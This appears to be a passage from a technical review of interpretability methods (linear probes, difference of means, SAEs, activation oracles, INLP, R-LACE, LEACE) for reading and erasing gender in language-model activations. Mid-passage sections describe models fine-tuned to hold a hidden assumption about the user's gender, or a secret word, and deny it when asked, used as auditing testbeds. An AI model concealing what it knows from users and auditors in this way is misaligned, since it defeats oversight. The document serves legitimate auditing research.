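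The same researchers did find cases where the activations helped. When they added a weak "pirate" direction to a model, the oracle detected it before the model's text had visibly changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also reports that an original oracle given the last 50 activations was better at explaining why a model was about to change course than the model itself was when given the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle's score dropped from 2.10 to 1.26 out of 5. A comparison with text can therefore also underestimate a verbalizer that receives too few activations.

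Whether information counts as privileged also depends on who reads the text, as the results for Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.8 on facts about authors showed. Bazzani and Mossing, who compared the two models, also cite a finding that several activation methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. This is discouraging for bias audits, which test whether changing the user's gender changes the model's behavior. The best evidence that verbalizers can read gender without relying on the text comes from models trained to conceal it, which the next section covers.

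### Checks to run

1. Train a text classifier on the same texts and labels as the probe, choose its design on validation data, and report its score with an interval. This takes minutes and doesn't require access to the model.
2. Test both the probe and the text classifier on a different source or topic. If only the text classifier falls to chance, the probe has learned more than wording.
3. Train a classifier on word counts and activations together, and see whether it beats word counts alone.
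4. Retrain the probe with random labels for names, or with the real labels shuffled within each topic, keeping the penalty the same.
5. Ask the verbalizer's original model the same question with the text in place of the activations, and ask the verbalizer with no activations at all.
6. Give the verbalizer identical words from different contexts. One conversation can open with "I'm a woman" and another with "I'm a man", and both can end with "Thanks for any advice." If the verbalizer receives only the activations from that last sentence and its scores for the two don't differ, its correct answers elsewhere probably come from nearby words.

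## Comparing the methods on the same data

Most of the scores so far come from different texts, models and attributes, so they don't show which method reads gender best. A fair comparison needs to test several methods on the same texts. Even then, the result depends on the information each method receives, because a method with 144 labeled examples has a large advantage over one with only a one-line description of the attribute.

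### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of detecting whether a text expresses a given concept. They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as references to JSON (a common data format), are automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope's SAE features.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that express it. The negative examples were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. Methods that learn from examples received 144 texts, half of which expressed the concept, and the test used about 72 others. The test also included a few hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a cable's female connector when the concept is "women".

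| Method | What it received | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 labeled texts | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 labeled texts | 0.940 |
| Language model that rates the text | The concept's description | 0.929 |
| Best SAE feature according to the labels | 144 labeled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 144 labeled texts | 0.914 |
| First component of random pairs | The same texts without labels | 0.712 |
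| SAE feature with the matching description | The concept's description | 0.695 |

The difference of means and the linear probe are effectively tied. Random pairs did much worse, as in the earlier worked example.

Much of the SAE's low score seems to come from feature descriptions that are wrong or too vague, as Wu and colleagues also suspect. Each concept is the description of one of the SAE's own features. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best separated the 144 training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the difference of means.

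Word counts alone score 0.914, which is a reason to be careful with all the high scores. On the scale from the previous section, with the ceiling at 1, the difference of means gets (0.942 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.33. Word counts probably score so high partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones. A method trained on these texts can learn to tell the two writers apart, whatever the concept. The SAE feature was chosen by its matching description, without training texts, so this difference could not affect the choice.

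Labels of this kind are also cheap. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so 144 cost less than a cent.

The scores also depend on how common the concept is. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At layer 31 of the larger model, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.73 for the difference of means, from 0.91 to 0.68 for the probe, from 0.72 to 0.27 for the SAE feature, and from 0.89 to 0.50 for the language model's ratings. The language model can only rate a text 0, 1 or 2, so the cut-off can't be raised above 2 to reduce false alarms. Women and men are both common among users, so the balanced scores are a better guide for them, but the drop matters more for rarer groups, such as non-binary users.

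AxBench also tests steering, with an overall score from 0 to 2 for whether the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The difference of means scored 0.239, the SAE feature 0.165 and the probe 0.098. So the probe's direction is as good as the difference of means for reading a concept, but less than half as good for producing it. This fits the earlier distinction between vectors that read a property and vectors that store it. Prompting the model to express the concept scored 0.894.

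### An agent that writes its own contrast pairs

AxBench didn't include activation oracles. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested one on ten AxBench concepts at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, along with SAE features and an agent they built. The agent is GPT-4o-mini with a database of 26 million activations, each stored with its surrounding text, and tools for averaging, subtracting and projecting vectors.

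To describe an unknown activation, the agent retrieves similar ones from the database and looks for a theme in their texts. It averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction, removes that direction from the original activation, and searches again with what remains. For a passage about a song, the first search might return texts about music in general, and a later search might return texts about record charts.

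The agent uses a simpler procedure to detect a known concept. It writes 25 sentences as minimal pairs, runs them through Gemma and computes a difference of means. A text's score is the highest projection among its tokens. Except that a language model writes the pairs, this is the contrast-pair method from earlier, so we can learn little about the database from the scores below.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
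|---|---|---|
| Agent's difference of means | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The agent never saw AxBench's training texts, so it couldn't have learned to distinguish GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. It still scored 0.892, not far below the 0.921 that the difference of means reached at this layer in AxBench. The concepts differ, but this suggests that most of the success of such directions doesn't come from differences between the two models' writing.

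The oracle's drop on hard negatives is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only 48 hard negatives, between two and eight per concept. For a concept with two, ranking one of them above every positive text lowers the AUROC by 0.5. The oracle also received one activation averaged over the whole response, which dilutes a single mention of JSON. The other two methods could use the strongest token.

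Balasubramanian and Feizi also used each method to name the five main concepts in averaged activations from US Congressional bills and Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent covered more of the main themes than the SAE or the oracle. About 24% of the oracle's concepts for the bills and 31% for Wikipedia were near-duplicates of its earlier ones. However, the agent did poorly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal texts, and the researchers then added some. Being able to do this without retraining is an advantage, but the agent's final score includes a correction for this test that the other methods did not get.

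### SAEs and a probe on gendered words

None of these comparisons is about gender, but Joshi and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on the same word pairs and biographies as their autoencoder for differences between texts. They used the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the scores are again correlations with the true concept.

| Method | Gendered word pairs | Online biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Their autoencoder for differences | 0.90 | 0.82 |
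| Linear probe, with labels | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Three SAEs they trained themselves | 0.82–0.84 | 0.57–0.78 |

Small differences between these correlations, which are not accuracies, may not matter much for classification. Suppose a direction's projections are normally distributed for women and for men, with the same standard deviation and the same number of texts in each group. If the two averages are four standard deviations apart, the correlation with the label is 2 / √(2² + 1) = 0.89, and a cut-off at the midpoint classifies 97.7% of the texts correctly. If they are three standard deviations apart, the correlation is 0.83 and the accuracy is 93.3%. So all of the methods could be fairly good classifiers on single words.

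The gap on biographies is more serious. Biographies vary in many ways at once, and gender is correlated with profession. In a separate test with two correlated concepts, the Gemma Scope SAE's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.77, while the autoencoder for differences stayed at 0.90. It would be useful to know whether the same happens with gender and profession.

### Models that know the user's gender and deny it

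The best test for our purposes uses models that behave as if they know the user's gender but don't disclose it. In October 2025, researchers released two such models, both fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B. One treats every user as a woman, and the other treats every user as a man.

To make the "female" model, the researchers trained Gemma on 500 conversations in which the answers suit a woman. For example, when a user asks how much iron someone like them needs, the answer is 18 mg a day, the usual recommendation for women aged 19 to 50. In the "male" model's version, the answer is 8 mg. The researchers also trained each model on 150 conversations in which it declines to answer when users ask about their own gender, and on 75 that cover questions about the model's gender. They added the 75 because the models had begun to confuse "my gender" with "your gender".

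Training the first versions of the models without ordinary chats strongly biased their activations towards the secret. The researchers later added ordinary chats, which now make up 90% of the training data. Scores from the earlier and later versions aren't comparable, even though both start from the same Gemma model.

This design addresses the main problem described in the previous section. Both models receive the same prompts, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", so a classifier given only the prompt can't exceed 50% accuracy. A readout that does better must be using something that fine-tuning put into the model.

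In the original tests, another language model acted as an auditor and guessed the gender from a prompt, the reply and the output of one tool. One tool listed the words closest to the activations, much like the logit lens. Another listed descriptions of SAE features, favoring those that were strongly active in that case but rarely active in others. Both tools improved the auditor's guesses. On ordinary prompts, they did not improve the guesses when applied to the original Gemma, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning. The word lists sometimes included words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor.

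The most effective method didn't need activations. The auditor wrote the opening of a reply, or of a message from the user, and let the model continue it. This revealed the gender more than 90% of the time. The models had presumably learned to refuse direct questions about the gender, but not to avoid revealing it when continuing a text.

Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles on the same models, and Balasubramanian and Feizi tested three methods:

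| Method | Test by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% |
| SAE feature descriptions | Balasubramanian and Feizi | 72% |
| Activation oracle | Balasubramanian and Feizi | 91% |
| Agent's difference of means | Balasubramanian and Feizi | 94% |
| Oracle trained only on system prompts | Karvonen and colleagues | 91% |
| Full oracle, all tokens | Karvonen and colleagues | 97.0% |
| Full oracle, last ten tokens | Karvonen and colleagues | 99.5% |

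Balasubramanian and Feizi got the SAE's 72% accuracy by keeping only the descriptions that explicitly mention gender. Without this filter, accuracy fell to chance. An auditor can apply the filter only after deciding to look for gender, which makes the SAE less appealing as a method meant to find things nobody asked about.

The oracle trained only on system prompts could read gender here without training on the labeled gender questions that the full oracle saw. But its 91% came from the best of six learning rates, the setting that controls the size of each training step, and the next-best rate gave only 65%. In a real audit, nobody would know the right answer in advance or be able to tell which of these two versions to trust. The full oracle was much more stable, with similar scores at five of the six rates.

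The agent's difference of means may not be better than an oracle, despite scoring 94% against 91%. With about 400 prompts, a gap of three points could easily be luck. The choice of layer may also have hurt the oracle. Balasubramanian and Feizi read activations about three quarters of the way through the model, where the SAE does well, while Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles did better on these models halfway through. The difference of means also had extra information in this test, because the agent subtracted the original Gemma's activations from those of the fine-tuned model. An auditor often doesn't have the original model. Even so, 94% is impressive for a direction computed from a handful of sentences that a language model wrote.

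All of these results depend on only two models. Each model's secret is the same for every prompt, so the hundreds of prompts are not independent tests. A useless readout could give the same answer to every prompt for a given model, based on an accidental difference between the two models. It would have a one in four chance of being right about both, and would then score 100%. A convincing test would need a dozen or more models, trained separately on different conversations.

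The task is also easier than reading gender in an ordinary chatbot. A readout here only has to detect a constant shift that fine-tuning added, whereas an auditor of an ordinary chatbot has to find out which users the model represents as women. The probes on real conversations did much worse, and their results are a better guide to how hard it is to audit an ordinary chatbot.

The models may also not hold their assumption consistently. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the "female" model still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new scenarios. If the oracle nearly always answers "female" for this model, it may be detecting a permanent trace of the training instead of what the model assumes at that moment. This is only a suspicion, because the two studies used different prompts. Running the oracle on the scenarios where the model treats the user as a man could test it.

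### Hidden words and blind spots

The secret-word models, which hint at a word without writing it, are a harder test because there are many more possible answers. They also show how much a score can depend on the set-up. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle found the word in 21% of cases, while the best earlier method that reads activations found it in 4%. Balasubramanian and Feizi used the publicly released version of the same oracle and report 80% for it, 73% for their agent and 51% for the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues prompted the models to state the word outright, which a model can refuse to do without representing the word in its activations. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked for hints, and also accepted closely related answers, such as "fire" for "flame".

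For the secret words, the agent did search its database, and a single search was enough to reach 73%. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as direct evidence that the oracle also succeeds largely by retrieval, matching activations to similar ones from its training. That conclusion is too strong, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. But the result does show that an oracle's score is evidence of something more sophisticated only if it beats a simple search.

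An oracle can also fail on information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". One might expect an oracle to read a model better after training on that model's own activations, but the opposite happened. These are the results for models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game:

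| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A plausible explanation is that the last oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in every training activation, whatever the question, and so never helped distinguish one answer from another. For models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints, all three oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

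The same thing could happen with gender. If a company's chatbot treats every user as a man, an oracle trained on that chatbot might learn to ignore the assumption an auditor is looking for. It seems safer to train the oracle on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues did, and to check it on a few models whose secrets are known.

Linear probes identified the hidden word with near-perfect accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to it. But probes have an easier task than oracles, because they train on labeled examples and choose among five words, while an oracle can answer with any word. More seriously, activations from the same fine-tuned model appear in both the training and test data. There are only 20 fine-tuned models, four for each word, so a probe could learn to recognize each model and match it to its word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* acknowledges this problem. A better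 test would train the probe on three of the four models for each word and test it on the fourth. The concealed-gender models have the same problem. There are only two, so a probe trained on both could score 100% by learning to tell them apart.

### Choosing a method

For gender, the difference of means is a good method to try first, since a language model can write the contrast pairs in minutes and no other method clearly beats it in these tests. An oracle is more useful when the auditor has many questions, and an SAE or an NLA is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask.

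In the table below, the AxBench scores are AUROCs and the concealed-gender scores are accuracies. The oracle's AxBench score covers only ten concepts. A dash means that none of the studies above tested the method.

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Output | AxBench | Concealed gender | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | A few dozen texts or pairs | Seconds | One number | 0.94 | 94% | Includes anything else that differs between the groups |
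| Linear probe | About a hundred texts or more | Seconds to minutes | A probability | 0.94 | – | Learns accidental cues in the training texts |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | None | Little if a public SAE exists; about a billion activations to train one | Strengths of described features | 0.70 | 72% | Wrong descriptions; misses cases such as "Lily" |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | About a hundred texts | As above | Strength of one feature | 0.92 | – | Picks a feature for something correlated with gender |
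| Activation oracle | None for a new question; about 400,000 examples in its training | About 12 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model | An answer in words | 0.88 | 91–99.5% | Confident guesses; blind spots |
| NLA | None | 576 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model | A description | – | – | Invented details; leaves gender out |
| Language model reading the text | None | One model call per text | A rating or an answer | 0.93 | 50% from the prompt alone | Misses whatever the text doesn't reveal |

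## Removing one direction and measuring what remains readable

A linear probe reads gender along a single direction, so removing that direction from the activations ought to make gender unreadable. To remove a direction w, a researcher subtracts from each activation x the part that lies along w:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

The projection w · x′ is then 0 for every text, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. But a new probe trained on the changed activations often predicts gender almost as well as the old one. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, using the online biographies and activations from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A linear probe classified 99.1% of new biographies correctly. After they removed the direction that logistic regression had found, a new probe still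 classified 98.7% correctly.

Removing one direction may hardly change the model's behavior either. In an experiment on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a linear classifier distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy, using activations from the middle of the network. After the classifier's direction was removed, a new classifier still reached 90%, and the model's output was almost the same. The model became noticeably worse at using gender only after more than five directions were removed. However, another method found one direction that mattered much more, so this result may not mean that GPT-2 spreads gender over many dimensions.

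### Iterative nullspace projection

If one removal isn't enough, the obvious next step is to repeat it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations.
2. Remove the classifier's direction from every activation, using the formula above.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and remove its direction too.
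4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. (The nullspace in the name is the set of activations for which the classifier's projection is zero.)

They tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words furthest towards "he", the 7,500 furthest towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could separate the "he" words from the "she" words perfectly at first. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs, such as "she" and "he", instead left it at 80.7%. The researchers concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions make up the gender subspace.

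That conclusion is strange because they labeled the words by each word's projection onto the difference between "he" and "she", so a single direction determined every gender label. That direction was also one of the ten hand-picked directions. A classifier that still worked after that direction was removed must have relied on other properties that tend to correlate with gender in these vectors.

### Training the removal against the classifier

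*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) instead looks for the removal that makes gender hardest for any linear classifier to predict. Its method, R-LACE, is a game in which two players take turns making small changes. One adjusts a classifier to predict gender as well as possible, and the other adjusts the removal to make the classifier's loss as large as possible. The search is difficult because a mixture of two removals isn't a proper removal, so R-LACE allows such mixtures during training.

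The results on the biographies, again with BERT, were very different from those of INLP:

| What the researchers removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| One INLP direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100 INLP directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| One R-LACE direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the largest group | 53.5% | 30.0% |

One well-chosen direction did the work of 100 and left the profession almost as easy to read as before.

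In the GPT-2 experiment, removing one R-LACE direction reduced the accuracy of new classifiers to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have fit better. On a scale where 1 means the model always strongly prefers the expected pronoun, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Removing the ordinary classifier's direction lowered the score only to 0.82. The two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine of 0.6. Removing the R-LACE direction still left most of the model's preference in place, so GPT-2 does not keep gender in that direction alone.

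Any removal method has to be tested with a newly trained classifier. Ravfogel and Twiton's team also fine-tuned BERT to prevent a gender classifier, trained alongside it, from working. By the end, that classifier's accuracy was close to chance, but newly trained classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains this by proving that a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if the groups' average activations differ. This holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimizes. A loss is convex if the average loss over several probe scores is never lower than the loss at their average.

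One half of the proof is short and assumes that women and men have the same average activation. For any linear probe, replacing each person's score with their group's average score can't raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the probe is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average activation, so everyone now has the same score. The original probe was therefore no better than some constant guess.

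For the other half, suppose that the averages differ, and start with the best constant guess for logistic regression. It gives everyone the probability π, the share of women in the data, and all its weights are zero. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is

−π(1 − π)(m_w − m_m)

where m_w and m_m are the average activations of women and men. This isn't zero, so a small step of the weights along m_w − m_m lowers the loss, and a linear probe can beat the constant guess.

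So a researcher can defeat linear probes just by making the averages equal, and removing the difference-of-means direction does this in one step. The probe's direction is generally different. In the earlier two-number example, the women's activations average (1, 1) and the men's average (−1, −1), so the difference of means lies along (1, 1), while the best probe's direction is (1, 16).

If we remove the probe's direction, everything left lies along (16, −1), the direction at right angles to it. The women's average position on that line is 15/√257 = 0.94, where √257 is the length of (16, −1). The variance along the line is (16² × 4 + 0.25) / 257 = 3.99, so the standard deviation is 2.00. The women's average is therefore 0.94 / 2.00 = 0.47 standard deviations above the midpoint, and a new probe is right for Φ(0.47) = 68% of texts.

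If we instead remove (1, 1), what remains lies along (1, −1), where both groups have an average of 0 and the same spread, so no probe of any kind can beat 50%.

INLP needs two rounds here because a classifier still reaches 68% after the first. Two rounds remove both dimensions and leave nothing, even though removing one direction would have been enough. The number of rounds therefore measures how poorly the classifier's directions suit removal, and is weak evidence of how many dimensions the model uses for gender.

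Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain the same thing geometrically. Ravfogel's word-vector experiments used support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two groups. The resulting direction depends only on the points at the edges of the groups, whereas a difference of means also depends on the points deep inside, where most of the data may be. On the same GloVe vectors, removing the difference-of-means direction once made gender as hard for a linear classifier to read as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did.

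As a side effect, INLP brought the similarities between word vectors closer to human judgments. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by removing the difference of means and then some random directions, so the later rounds of INLP seem to affect the vectors much as random removals do.

Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organization SaferAI, ran similar tests on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Probe directions again captured little of the gender information the model used, and R-LACE did much better. Fabien's own method, which searches for the direction with the largest effect on the model's output, did slightly better still. On ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns, Fabien's method worked much less well, but removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well.

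### Removing gender with the smallest change

Many removals make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − ((w · (x − μ)) / (w · v)) v

where μ is the overall average, v is the difference of means and w is the direction of the best linear probe in the worked example, the inverse covariance times v. LEACE uses the probe's direction to measure how much to subtract, and then subtracts it along the difference of means. This puts the earlier distinction to work, since w reads gender and v stores it.

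In the example, v = (2, 2), w = (0.5, 8) and μ = (0, 0), so w · v = 17. For the average woman, w · x = 8.5, and LEACE subtracts half of (2, 2), which moves her activation to (0, 0). The average man's activation moves to (0, 0) as well. The last column of this table gives the average squared distance that an activation moves:

| Removal | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
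| None | 98% | 0 |
| The probe's direction | 68% | 1.39 |
| The difference of means | 50% | 4.13 |
| LEACE | 50% | 2.47 |

LEACE hides gender as well as the plain removal does, with about 40% less change.

Changing activations more than necessary can distort an experiment. Belrose and colleagues repeated a study that removed information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. The damage was greatest at layer 6 when INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but at layer 11 when LEACE removed 17. Because INLP removed almost half of the dimensions, much of the damage may have had nothing to do with parts of speech, and someone using only INLP would probably have picked the wrong layer.

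### Equal averages can hide a lot

The theorem concerns the loss, and a probe can be accurate even when its loss is no better than a constant guess. Suppose that 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are professors, that the reverse is true of the men, and that an activation has only one number:

| | Nurses | Professors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Men | −4 | 1 | 0 |

Logistic regression learns a weight of zero here, as the theorem requires. But a cut-off at 0 that labels negative numbers "woman" is right 80% of the time, in effect by guessing that every nurse is a woman.

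Among the nurses alone, a cut-off at −2.5 identifies gender perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this problem in 2020, also using nurses as their example. Their remedy was to train each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the problem in practice in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, where they applied LEACE to activations from image models. In all four models they tested on photographs of faces, the removed attribute was still readable among images that shared another attribute.

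He and colleagues also prove that removing gender within each profession can't solve the problem completely. Suppose that female and male nurses have the same average activation n, and that female and male professors have the same average p. Then all the women average 0.8n + 0.2p and all the men average 0.2n + 0.8p. The difference is 0.6(n − p), which is zero only if n = p, when no linear probe can tell nurses from professors. As long as profession and gender are correlated, a researcher can't hide gender overall, hide it within each profession, and keep the profession readable all at once.

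BERT-based classifiers recognize some professions more reliably for one gender than for the other. Removing gender with LEACE cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose again to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the changed activations. The new classifier may have used gender information that remained within professions, which could explain part of the rise.

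The guarantee also covers only the texts that the researcher used to compute the averages. On those texts, a fully trained logistic regression has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so testing on them is uninformative, as He and colleagues point out. On new texts, the averages will differ slightly. Naowarat and colleagues used different biographies for computing the removal, training the new probe and testing it. After they removed the difference of means or applied LEACE, probes were still about 58% accurate, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the larger group. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to recognize professions, the probes were 67–69% accurate.

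A few extreme activations can also pull a group's average far from most of its members, and making the averages equal then does little to mix the two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using a kind of median instead, but this median takes too much computation to find in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

### Refitting the probe

Researchers often remove a probe's direction to find out whether a model needs the attribute. If the model performs just as well afterward, they conclude that it doesn't. They are assuming that removing the direction also removes the attribute, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested that assumption.

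The tests used small models with four layers and 128 numbers per activation. The five designs were a transformer and four networks that carry a running memory instead of using attention. Each model learned one of three tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports after each digit whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, it tracks how a series of swaps has rearranged three objects. In the bracket task, it reports how deeply the current position is nested. Four training runs for each combination of design and task produced 60 models.

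After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe was within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. On parity and permutations, the removal lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. The attribute was still readable, so this small drop isn't evidence that the models didn't need it, although it would usually count as such.

Jiang then ran INLP until new probes were at chance or 100 directions were gone. To check that the damage didn't come merely from removing so many dimensions, Jiang also removed equally many random ones. The losses below are shares of the model's accuracy above chance, and each range covers the averages for the five designs:

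| Task | Directions removed | Loss with INLP | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 66–100 | 0.46–0.97 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Permutations | 77–100 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Brackets | 100 | 0.70–0.93 | 0.31–0.64 |

On the first two tasks, the models clearly depended on something in the removed directions. For brackets, removing any 100 of the 128 dimensions does a lot of damage, so removing 32 gives a cleaner comparison. The transformer then lost 0.83 when INLP chose the directions and 0.04 when they were random.

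As before, these counts don't measure how many dimensions the models use. The direction a classifier finds in round 50, for example, may also carry other information that the model needs, and removing random directions doesn't control for that. Repeating the test with LEACE would better show how much the models depend on parity itself.

In one run, Mamba, one of the designs with a running memory, still solved the parity task after Jiang removed 23 directions, even though a new probe then scored only 51.4%, near chance. This is puzzling because Jiang removed the directions after the last layer, so only the output head, and perhaps a normalization step, came after the removal. The output may have relied on a signal that the linear probe couldn't read, but it is hard to say more from a single run.

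Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768 numbers per activation, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. On parity, removing 256 directions reduced their performance by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions. These reductions may underestimate how much the models depend on the attribute, because probes were still above chance when the removal stopped in 12 of the 16 runs on the pretrained models.

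### What nonlinear probes can still read

Even a perfect linear removal can leave gender fully readable to a nonlinear probe. In the table of nurses and professors, women are at −1 or 4 and men at −4 or 1, so a probe that can learn two separate ranges for each gender classifies everyone correctly.

The same thing happens with real word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network could still predict gender from the GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Its accuracy was 81.6% after Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the difference of means, and above 90% after R-LACE. The result also depends on the type of nonlinear probe. A support vector machine with curved boundaries was at chance after INLP but above 90% after R-LACE, so a single failed nonlinear probe is weak evidence that gender is gone.

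Linear removal can show only a limited amount about a language model, because later layers are nonlinear and may be able to recover gender from activations in which no linear probe can find it. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer, from first to last, computing each removal from activations that the earlier removals have changed. This stops linear information about gender from reappearing in later layers, at least on the texts used to compute the removals, but gender could still pass through in nonlinear form.

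Removing nonlinear information is much harder. Earlier methods that protected against one family of nonlinear probes often failed against another. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) made progress by trying to match the whole distribution of activations across groups instead of only the averages. They almost completely removed gender from GloVe vectors, treating neutral words as a third group. How hard gender is to recover depends on how many dimensions the method keeps, and keeping fewer leaves less room for other information.

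Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can stop every nonlinear probe from detecting gender without damaging the activations, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain gender in encrypted form. Finding it would then be as hard as breaking the encryption, and they expect removing it to be at least as hard as finding it.

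## Reading attributes with several values or several senses

The average activations of two groups differ along a single direction, so removing one well-chosen direction can prevent linear probes from recovering a two-valued gender label. With three groups, the averages can differ along two directions, and a readout that returns one number may miss part of the difference.

### Three labels, two directions

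Suppose an activation has two numbers, which average (2, 0) for women, (−2, 0) for men and (0, 3) for non-binary users. Within each group, both numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The direction from the men's average to the women's is (4, 0), so projecting onto it keeps only the first number. That number averages 0 for non-binary users, so a cut-off at 0 labels half of them "woman" and half "man".

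Cut-offs at −1 and 1 allow a middle answer, and this readout is right for 84% of women and men and 68% of non-binary users. However, texts with no hint of gender may also fall in the middle. If they average (0, 0), the woman-minus-man axis can't distinguish them from texts by non-binary users. A readout that uses both numbers and picks the nearest average is right for about 94% of people in the three groups. It can also recognize texts with no hint of gender, because their average is three standard deviations from the non-binary one.

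Non-binary users don't necessarily fall in the middle of the axis either. If their average position were (1.5, 3), a cut-off at 0 would label 93% of them "woman".

With k groups, subtracting one group's average from each of the others gives k − 1 vectors. The difference between any two groups' averages is a combination of these vectors, so the averages differ in at most k − 1 dimensions. With three gender groups, for example, one direction would be enough if the non-binary average were on the line between the other two.

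The usual probe for several labels computes a score w_c · x + b_c for each label c and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(w_c · x + b_c) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Adding the same vector to all the w's changes none of the probabilities, so only the differences between the w's matter. This again gives at most k − 1 directions.

The difference of means also extends to several labels. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one group's average from the other's for every pair of groups, stacks the resulting vectors and uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of them. Three genders give three difference vectors, but "man minus non-binary" is "woman minus non-binary" minus "woman minus man", so two directions cover all three.

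Finding the texts is harder. The survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) counts 72 studies (68%) that represent only women and men, and 18 (17%) that include non-binary people.

### Random groups also form triangles

The average activations for three genders can form a triangle even if the model doesn't represent three genders. Suppose activations have 3,584 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and we divide 300 texts at random into three groups of 100. Each group's average will be about √(3,584 / 100) ≈ 6 from the true average. The three averages will be about 8.5 apart, so they will form a nearly regular triangle.

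A similar problem led to a dispute over the shapes of concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier theory of gendered word pairs to categories such as kinds of animals in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In their account, categories form polytopes, which are shapes with corners and flat sides, and the vector for a broad category is perpendicular to the differences between its subcategories. They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

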